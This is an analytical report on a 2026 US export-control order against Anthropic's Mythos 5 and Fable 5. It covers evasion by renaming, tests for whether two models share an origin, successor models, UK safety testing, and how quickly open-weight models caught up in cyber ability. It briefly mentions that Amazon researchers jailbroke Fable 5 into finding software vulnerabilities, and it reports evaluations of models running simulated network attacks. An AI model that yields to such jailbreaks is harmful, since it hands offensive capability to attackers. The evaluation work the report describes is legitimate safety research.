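Companies can export many of these products without an individual licence under a licence exception, section 740.17 of the EAR. Depending on the product, they may have to send BIS a classification request or an annual self-classification report. If a company later changes the product's "cryptographic functionality", for example by adding an algorithm, it has to file again. It doesn't have to file again for patches, upgrades or new releases that leave that functionality unchanged, and the section expressly lists "name changes" among the changes that don't require a new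 filing.

A secure messaging app keeps its classification if the company renames it and redesigns the screens, but the company needs a new filing if it puts a new encryption algorithm in the next version, even if the app looks the same to users.

Another exception, in section 740.13, also depends on function. It lets companies send bug fixes for software they have lawfully exported, as long as the fixes go to the same recipient and don't enhance what the software can do.

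Applied by analogy to Fable 5, these rules would count training that made the model much better at writing exploits as a relevant change, but not a new name or a redesigned interface. This matches the stronger view in most rows of the table. It's only an analogy, though, because neither section governs a letter sent under section 744.22.

The encryption rule's approach is also harder to apply to a model. An engineer adds an encryption algorithm deliberately, and can check the code for it. But a model may get better at hacking just because Anthropic trained it to be a better programmer, and the company might find out only by testing it. The encryption rule works because BIS listed in advance the functions that matter, and Lutnick's letter has no such list.

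The consequences of falling outside the description differ too. Version 8 of an encryption product is still on the control list if it still encrypts, whatever paperwork it needs. But if a model isn't covered by the two names in the letter, no list entry controls it.

### Could Anthropic have called it something else?

While the order was in effect, one online commenter argued that the government hadn't shown it could restrict a company's internal use of models without public names. The commenter thought it would not be difficult to fine-tune a model slightly and then have a formally defensible reason to call it something else.

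Section 764.2(h) of the EAR forbids anyone to engage in a transaction or take any other action "with intent to evade" the regulations or an order under them. A defensible name does not protect a company that chose it to get around the letter. Suppose an Anthropic manager had written on 13 June, "Run a day of fine-tuning so we can call it 5.1 and give it back to the London office." That message would matter more to the case than any argument about what a model is.

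But the provision depends on intent. If Anthropic had planned version 5.1 since May for ordinary engineering reasons, releasing it in June wouldn't be evasion merely because the letter named version 5.

Strict liability also helps the government, because BIS can generally impose civil penalties without proving that an exporter knew it was breaking the rules. A federal appeals court upheld this approach in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). Under the 2018 Act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation and can include up to 20 years in prison. If Anthropic honestly believed that a quantised copy was a separate model and a court disagreed, the company could still owe a civil penalty.

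Strict liability doesn't broaden the letter, however. The company can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the letter covered the copy, but the government still has to show that the letter did cover it. The better view is that the letter doesn't apply to a distilled model, in which case there would be no violation.

Under the EAR, a company unsure whether a control covers a later version or modified copy can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether a transaction needs a licence. BIS is supposed to answer within 30 days, but the order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so an answer might have arrived after the order ended.

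The government's simplest response to a renamed model is to send another letter. This needs no public rulemaking and, according to Kessler's testimony as reported by S&P Global, no review by other agencies. Lutnick's first letter came three days after the models' release, so a company that escaped it on a technicality might soon receive another.

The renaming trick is therefore nearly useless for a model on public sale. It is more plausible for internal use, which was the commenter's main point. Lutnick can't name a model he doesn't know about, and a developer may use an unreleased model for months. The commenter conceded that the government could probably still control a large, visible American company if it wanted to, but thought this would take more than export-control orders.

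### How to check whether two models are the same

If Commerce suspected that "Claude Sonata" was really Mythos 5, it should first ask for the training records. These can show which checkpoint a training run started from, what data it used and when it ended. The developer can also compute a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, from each weights file. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't show that one model is a slightly altered copy of another.

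The EAR require exporters to keep records of their export transactions for five years, but it's not clear that this covers logs from internal training runs. The reliability of any records also depends on the company that keeps them, so an investigator might want evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), developed a test of whether companies that host open models, such as Meta's Llama, serve the weights that the developer published. The tester only needs to be able to send prompts to the hosted model and read its answers. Because a model's answers vary, the tester sends each prompt several times to both the hosted model and a trusted reference copy, then compares the two sets of answers.

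The comparison uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the hosted model, E means the average over many pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. A simple k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 60 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 50. Then MMD² is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50, or 20. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be about 60 and the result would be close to zero. To check whether a result of 20 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and see how often a difference that large appears.

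With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of changes, meaning it detected a typical change, such as quantisation or fine-tuning, about three times in four. When the test was applied to 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

For an export control, this test is often too sensitive. It would flag a quantised copy of Mythos 5 as different, although the letter almost certainly covers that copy. It would probably also distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5 on questions about hacking, where one of them hands over to Opus 4.8, but not on questions about cooking. Commerce would also need a reference to compare against, and Anthropic holds the only authorised copies of the weights. Government testers could perhaps save a large set of answers for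 this purpose during pre-release testing.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) presents a method for such checks that reportedly costs about 30 times less than earlier ones. It looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two possible next words. A tiny change to the weights can tip the balance, so these prompts reveal a change with far fewer queries. The method can help detect that a provider has quietly replaced the weights behind "claude-fable-5", but it can't determine whether the replacement is a minor update or a new model.

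*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents a test for whether two sets of weights were trained independently, which is closer to the legal question. Training starts from random weights, and a fine-tuned copy keeps traces of the original's starting weights. The test measures how similar the two models' weights or internal activity are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's internal units in ways that don't affect what it does and measures the similarity again. If the models are independent, they should be no more similar before the shuffling than after it. If they are much more similar before, they almost certainly share an origin.

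The team tested this on 21 open models (210 pairs) and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin, even when a model had since been heavily fine-tuned. They also built a second version for copies that someone has tried to disguise or whose architecture has changed. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and the second version could identify which parts of the smaller model came from the larger one.

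An investigator needs both sets of weights for this method. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a related method that needs only the original developer's training records and a way to query the suspected copy. Models tend to predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. If the suspected copy predicts the original's training examples better the later they came in the original's training run, it probably descends from the original. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of small open models, the evidence of descent was overwhelming in all but six cases.

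These ancestry tests would help identify disguised copies, but they wouldn't settle whether the letter covers them. If Anthropic did make Mythos 5 by training Mythos Preview further, the tests would show the two as close relatives, yet apparently only one needed a licence. A distilled model trained from its own random starting weights should test as independent, even if it had learned most of what Mythos 5 could do.

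None of the tests measures capability. Two models can share almost all their weights but differ greatly in how well they write exploits, if one has had the right extra training. Two laboratories can also separately train models that are equally good at writing exploits, and every test here would correctly show that the models are different and unrelated. Someone would have to test both models on attacking the same software to find that they are equally dangerous.

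## What happened when the next model finished training?

Within about five weeks of the June order, Anthropic was internally using a model more capable than Mythos 5, and within three months it had released another. No export control is known to have applied to either. The government relied instead on promises, requests and the threat of another letter. These gave it some influence over what Anthropic released, but didn't clearly extend to models the company kept internal.

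### How a successor starts outside the order

Suppose one of Anthropic's engineers in San Francisco is a Canadian citizen on a work visa. On 13 June she can't use Mythos 5 unless Anthropic gets a licence. But she can keep helping to train the next model, because the letter, as published, restricts access to two named models and has no terms about training new ones.

When the training run ends, Anthropic has a set of weights that Commerce has never named. If the company trained them from scratch, the order doesn't cover them, and the engineer can start using the new model the same day, even though the weaker one is still off limits to her. The new model can also write code and generate training data for the model after it. Commerce can send another letter naming the new model, but officials have to know it exists, and the EAR don't require a developer to tell anyone that a training run has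 finished.

The order could still restrict work on the next model if Anthropic built it by training Mythos 5 further. Foreign staff would need a licence to handle the starting weights, and the new model might count as a modified copy. A cautious company might also keep foreign staff away from any successor during the dispute, since Commerce could quickly name that model too. There is no public account of what Anthropic's lawyers told its staff in June.

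### Andrew Curran's report

On 21 June, nine days after the order, the AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that a more capable version of Mythos had "emerged from training". He didn't know whether Anthropic would call it Mythos 5.1 or Mythos 6, or keep it internal to speed up further development. He gave no source, but pointed out that the original Mythos had finished training on 7 February, which would have given the company 134 days to produce another.

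Anthropic's later disclosures support Curran's post but don't quite confirm it. On 14 August the company published a risk report on the models it had as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one was an unreleased model, Model 2, which staff used "heavily", along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 therefore existed by 15 July, 33 days after the order and 24 days after Curran's post. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as one of two successors to Mythos 5. The other, Model 1, was only about as capable as Mythos 5.

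The size of the improvement depends on the test. In CoBench, an internal Anthropic test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. On Anthropic's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't try to give it a full range of general skills.

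Model 2 fits the last of Curran's possibilities, a model kept internal to speed up development. Mythos 5.1 fits less well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that 5.1 is neither Model 1 nor Model 2 and gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026, the month in which Curran said the new model was already finished. Mythos 5.1 could still be that model if Anthropic kept training it after 21 June, as developers often do.

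Curran may have been guessing. A leading developer nearly always has another model in training, so anyone who announces that one has just finished will often be roughly right. Mowshowitz made a similar point in Curran's favour in June, when he doubted that Curran would make the claim up and thought that even a pure guess wouldn't be far off.

The exact date isn't very important, because if Lutnick had left the order in place until 15 July, Anthropic would have had a stronger model in heavy use that the order didn't name.

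### How much did the order slow Anthropic's research?

Mowshowitz argued in late June that the order had slowed Anthropic only briefly. Staff had to use worse models to build the next Mythos while they couldn't use Mythos 5, but if Curran was right, that period might already be over. Curran thought that keeping Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public probably sped up development slightly, because it freed resources Anthropic would have spent on serving customers. The policy analyst Dean Ball agreed that development might go faster, though he assumed that American companies had effectively stopped releasing new models until the government resolved the dispute.

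At the time, two estimates circulated of how much Mythos Preview, the model from April, helped Anthropic's researchers. They were roughly 4x and 1.55x. Neither measures what staff lost when Mythos 5 became unavailable.

The higher figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, mentioned in the company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched the company's experience, but it published almost nothing about the survey, not even the question it asked staff or what it meant by productivity.

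Greenblatt's own figure is for what he calls serial labour acceleration, which is how many times as fast Anthropic's staff would have to do everything, including meetings, for the company to be as productive without AI as it is now. His best guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he described it as low in confidence and precision. He thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

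Faster staff don't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and some progress comes simply from bigger training runs. Greenblatt's rough model is:

speed of progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 × C^0.45 + ⅓

Here L is the serial labour acceleration and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If C stays at 1, an L of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and an L of 1.55 makes it about 1.18 times as fast.

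These numbers give a rough upper limit on how much the order delayed Anthropic. At 1.18 times normal speed, Anthropic does nine days of normal work in 7.6 days, so losing all AI help for the nine days before Curran's post would have set it back by about 1.4 days. The staff survey's figure gives a delay of 3.9 days. Over the full 14 days until Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, the delay would be between two and six days.

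The actual loss was almost certainly smaller, because the staff still had other models. Everyone could use Claude Opus 4.8, and the order most likely didn't cover Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz says the preview scored 54.8% on CoBench, higher than Mythos 5, so an engineer who went back to it may have been no worse off for the kind of work CoBench measures.

In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took a different approach, starting from an eightfold rise in the average amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produced. That doesn't make researchers eight times as productive, because they also read, plan and argue, and they write more code when it takes less effort. In the simplest version of METR's model, their productivity is multiplied by 8^β, where β is the share of their time that they spent on coding before AI. If that share was a quarter, they are about 1.7 times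 as productive. For them to be four times as productive, it would have had to be two-thirds, which seems high for researchers, though perhaps not for engineers.

Anthropic's measurements don't show which estimate is better. The company says it hasn't seen AI cause a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but by Greenblatt's formula, even if AI made staff four times as fast, that pace would less than double.

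Mowshowitz also worried that if releasing its best model might get that model restricted, a company has a reason to keep it internal, where he thinks the biggest risks are. Anthropic says it has no plans to release Model 2, which seems to fit this concern, but it told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. In August, Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be too specialised or too dangerous to sell, or that Anthropic might not want to help its rivals speed up. He didn't list the export control as a possible reason.

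Well before June, Anthropic normally used new models internally before selling them. *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of that model's system card, dates the first internal deployment to 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The order may have strengthened this habit, but there isn't good evidence that it did, and Anthropic released two more Mythos models in the next five months.

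### Who could use Mythos 5.1 and 5.2?

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 0 |
| 21 June | Curran reports a more capable Mythos | 9 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restriction | 18 |
| 15 July | Latest date by which Model 2 existed | 33 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 81 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 150 |

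Anthropic released 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after launching Mythos 5 and Fable 5. As in June, it sold one set of weights under two names. Fable 5.1 was for general use, and Mythos 5.1 was for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Life scientists could apply through a verification programme, and Anthropic planned to open a similar one for cybersecurity soon. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Claude Security, so Mythos 5.1 benefits many more organisations than can use it directly.

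The 5.2 models followed 69 days later. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), describes a similar arrangement. Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

There is no report of a licence requirement for 5.1 or 5.2. One could exist unreported, since BIS sends "is informed" letters confidentially, but Anthropic couldn't have put Fable 5.1 or 5.2 on general sale under an order like June's, which took Fable 5 offline within hours. A narrower letter about Mythos 5.1 alone would be harder to notice, because Anthropic already limits who can use that version. Such a letter would be odd, though, since anyone worried about the weights would have to restrict Fable 5.1 too.

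If Commerce had left the June order in force until September, Anthropic would have had a good argument that it didn't cover 5.1, which the company describes as a new model. The argument would have been weaker if Anthropic had built 5.1 from Mythos 5's weights. If the argument had succeeded, a bank in London could have used Fable 5.1 but not the weaker Fable 5.

Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 in cyber, the area that had worried officials. Anthropic says that 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released by then, and that it matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests. The general improvement was modest. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the capability index and Mythos 5 scored 159.46, with overlapping margins of error. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released between the two, scored 160.73. The first model on sale to score slightly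 higher than Mythos 5 on this index therefore had neither "Mythos" nor "Fable" in its name, though it was much weaker than Mythos 5.1 on almost all the cyber tests.

Anthropic also relaxed one of the relevant safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets every customer look for software vulnerabilities in source code. The government had restricted Fable 5, a weaker model, partly because Amazon's researchers had used a jailbreak to make it find such vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 still blocks other risky requests, and Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

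The government may have learned more about the risk over the summer, or trusted the new safeguards more. By September, many public models could already find this sort of flaw. But a control that named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 wouldn't have required anyone to reconsider the question when 5.1 appeared.

### The dispute over British testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous capabilities, usually before their release. In April it found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before the September launch. According to the *Financial Times*, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI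 before release. Comparable American organisations did get access.

Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that British officials feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist. It also reported that a government spokesperson avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The same month, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it had still not received Mythos 5.1, which had already replaced that model.

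The Next Web suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether this was a single decision or a policy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

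The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. This is a reasonable argument for testing at home first, since a model that finds security holes is most useful to whoever gets it first, but a weaker one against letting a close ally test at the same time. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he's right, leaving out the British institute means a model gets less testing before its release to the public.

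The White House may also have led Anthropic to withhold 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it ordered companies in September to stop sharing models, and that Anthropic restricted 5.1 as a result. The dates don't quite fit, because any testing before a 1 September launch would have taken place in August. Perhaps officials had made an earlier request about 5.1. The claim that the policy applied to every new frontier model would fit that, but the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra in September, so American agencies would have had to finish with Astra first. Without an explanation from Anthropic or the White House, the cause remains uncertain.

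On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the change applied to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

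The British institute is a foreign government body, and therefore a foreign person under the EAR. If Commerce had named Mythos 5.1 in a letter like the one from June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute test it. The institute lost access anyway, though there was no letter, no legal basis and nothing it could appeal. Reports differ on whether the White House asked the companies or ordered them.

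### Did informal arrangements close the gap?

Informal arrangements mostly closed the gap for models that Anthropic released. Mythos 5.1 very plausibly advanced the frontier enough to fall under Anthropic's 30 June promise of early government access, and the *Financial Times* report suggests that American testers saw it before launch. This didn't require a new letter, because the promise covers models by what they can do rather than by names such as "Mythos 5" and "Fable 5". METR, which isn't part of the government, also had access for ten business days and concluded that the model was probably more capable than any public model at the time.

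The government also seems to have gained a say in who uses such models after release. In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story that ChinaTechNews republished, cited two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that decision themselves. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if officials comment on a list of customers and companies think it prudent to follow those comments. In that case, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic or the government turned down a particular applicant for Mythos 5.1.

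Anthropic committed to give the government access to models before a broad release. That commitment gives much less assurance of access to a model that stays internal, and Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2. The full terms are secret, so the company may have shown Model 2 to officials anyway. The public learned about it only from Anthropic's risk report, 30 days after the date the report covers.

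Anthropic publishes these reports under its own policy. Once it determines that the policy covers an internally deployed model, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how that model changes its risk analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post that quotes this rule, alleges that the company broke a related rule on publicly deployed models with Mythos. No export rule sets a deadline for telling the government.

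The remaining tool is the threat of another letter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made that threat fairly explicit in October. He had just become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House AI task force, responsible for the government's relationship with AI companies. He told The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. He recalled that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and had been under export controls "within two hours". He said the administration would "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

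The threat is credible because Commerce has carried it out once, and it isn't tied to any particular model. If Mythos 5.2 caused the same alarm tomorrow, Lutnick could change two words in the June letter and send it the same day. Companies that expect this have a strong reason to consult officials before a launch, and by September they appear to have been doing so.

But Michael was describing a way to punish companies that don't cooperate, not a rule about dangerous models. Developers can't use it to find out which models need a licence. It also depends on officials noticing a problem, and in June they acted because Amazon's chief executive called them about a model that was already on sale. No outside company can test a model like Model 2 and warn officials in the same way.

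Anthropic described Model 2 publicly on 14 August, so officials have known about it since then at the latest, but no letter like the one in June is known to have followed. Perhaps officials had stopped worrying about Anthropic's foreign employees, whom Lutnick had exempted for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Or perhaps they had only ever worried about customers, and the June order applied to Anthropic's staff only because its wording covered every foreign person.

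## What difference does it make if other models can do the same things?

The June letter applied only to Anthropic, so OpenAI could keep serving customers abroad, and a Chinese developer could publish an equally capable model for anyone to download. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already fairly close to Anthropic's models at hacking when the order took effect. A downloadable equivalent of Mythos 5 came out in November 2026, about five months after Mythos 5.

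A rival model weakens an export control more if its weights are public. OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's weights private, so it can block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model, anyone can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

### How close was GPT-5.5?

The most widely quoted comparison comes from AISI, the British institute, and uses the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The attack takes place on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines built for practising attacks. The model starts with access to the network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In April, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5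 in 2. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

One extra success in ten attempts is almost no evidence of which model is better. The comparison was also out of date by the June order, because AISI had since tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the newer checkpoint's score as 6 of 10, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Even this gap could be luck, since two equally good models would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish another range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

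Neither test included Mythos 5. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day before the order, Mythos 5 improved "modestly" on cyber benchmarks. So Anthropic probably had the best hacking model in June, with GPT-5.5 not very far behind.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

To measure this gap, AISI takes an open-weight model, finds an earlier closed model that scores about the same, and counts the months between their release dates.

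For its July estimate, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier in February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, just under 7 months before GLM-5.2. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

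Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate on the research group Epoch AI's own cyber index. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months in a study with 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. On 4 June, Andrew Strait, an AISI official, publicly suggested 5 to 7 months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). Commerce sent the letter eight days later, so it could already have had a rough idea of how long Mythos 5 would stay ahead of downloadable models.

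A lag in months can be converted into a difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. If that rate holds, the ratio between closed and open models is:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ 4.7)

A 4-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8 and a 7-month lag gives 2.8. If an open-weight model could manage a one-hour task, closed models could manage tasks of roughly two to three hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above this trend, so the real difference in the spring was probably larger.

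That jump was also the main reason to doubt that the lag would apply to Mythos 5. The July estimate matched open models with closed ones from before the jump, and AISI warned that the estimate didn't predict whether open models would make a similar jump.

The next open-weight model seemed to justify the warning. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and AISI and CAISI tested it jointly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards exploiting them. The best American models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

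Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The lag therefore looks shorter when measured between first successes than when measured by average performance. An attacker who can tolerate nine failures may care more about the time between first successes.

### When did a downloadable model match Mythos 5?

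Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one of about the same ability would appear between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. With the older lag of 6 to 10 months, it would appear between 9 December 2026 and 9 April 2027.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's new ranges. The estimate based on the July lag was right, while one based on the older lag would have been too late.

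| What caught up with Mythos 5 | Date | Time after Mythos 5's release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | 36 days or less |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
| Open-weight match, as estimated from the lag | 9 October 2026 to 9 January 2027 | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | November 2026 | 145 to 174 days |

The December test is the only one of these comparisons that includes Mythos 5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 in the same setup, with Mythos 5's safeguards switched off. The simulated networks, or ranges, were better protected than The Last Ones, and every machine on the first ran antivirus software. Martin (2026) gives the scores in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On the first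 range, Kimi finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither finished the hardest range, Zero Energy.

The number of attempts is again small. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the test can't show that the two models are exactly equal, though it makes a very large gap unlikely. The test also covers only attacks on networks. Kimi K3's worst results in July were in writing exploits, and K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 on the ranges but still be worse at that.

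The downloadable model is easier for an attacker to use, which the scores don't reflect. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't have to jailbreak it. Each successful attack cost about $42. Someone who wanted the same help from Fable 5 would first have to get past its classifiers.

Anthropic's own successor to Mythos 5 arrived at least two months before a downloadable model matched Mythos 5. If Commerce had kept the June order in force, from November it would have restricted abilities that anyone could get by downloading a model. By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had finished Zero Energy, which Mythos 5 could not. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to catch up with the newer frontier models in 2027.

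The lag may also depend partly on the controls. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that Moonshot distilled the model from a stronger one, which could explain Kimi K3's weak cyber scores. If Chinese developers rely heavily on answers from American models, cutting off their access would slow them down, and a control could stay useful for longer than the measured lag suggests. Eighteen days without Fable 5 was probably too short to show this effect.

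### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced similar limits without a letter. OpenAI began a restricted preview of the model on 26 June at the administration's request. During the preview, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that only users whom the White House had specifically approved could use the model, and that OpenAI would extend access over several weeks.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the administration "extended the restrictions" to GPT-5.6. That is a fair description of the practical effect, but nobody has reported that Commerce required a licence. OpenAI's arrangement was stricter for ordinary Americans than the terms of Lutnick's first letter, because they had to be on the list to use GPT-5.6 during its preview, while the letter left Anthropic free to serve US citizens in the United States.

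The preview seems to have lasted about two weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, describes safeguards for delivering the models "at scale, around the world".

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. One online commenter speculated that OpenAI may have chosen these names partly so that any future restriction would apply only to Sol, the largest, and not to everything called GPT-5.6. There is a simpler explanation, since Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also gives each of its sizes its own name. Separate names might not limit a restriction anyway. OpenAI treats all three models as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its own safety policy, so an official worried enough to name Sol would have good reason to name Terra and Luna too.

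### The security executives' objection

In an open letter of 14 June, security executives led by Alex Stamos argued that comparable capability already existed elsewhere, and that the shutdown took tools from defenders without removing the risk. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Firefox developer Mozilla, makes the same case in more detail in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

They were mostly right about closed American models. GPT-5.5 could finish the same simulated attack, though less often than the newer Mythos Preview. By August, UK AISI and CAISI had counted four publicly released closed models that had finished it.

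Their argument was weaker for downloadable models. Krikorian wrote that in the week of the ban Chinese laboratories had put "comparable models in anyone's hands", citing GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7-Code, though he conceded that this didn't prove parity with Mythos. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The claim in Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, also from June, was likewise about five months premature. The article does usefully point out that skilled researchers were getting better at finding bugs with weaker open models. AISI tests the models working alone, so its results may understate what an expert can do with one.

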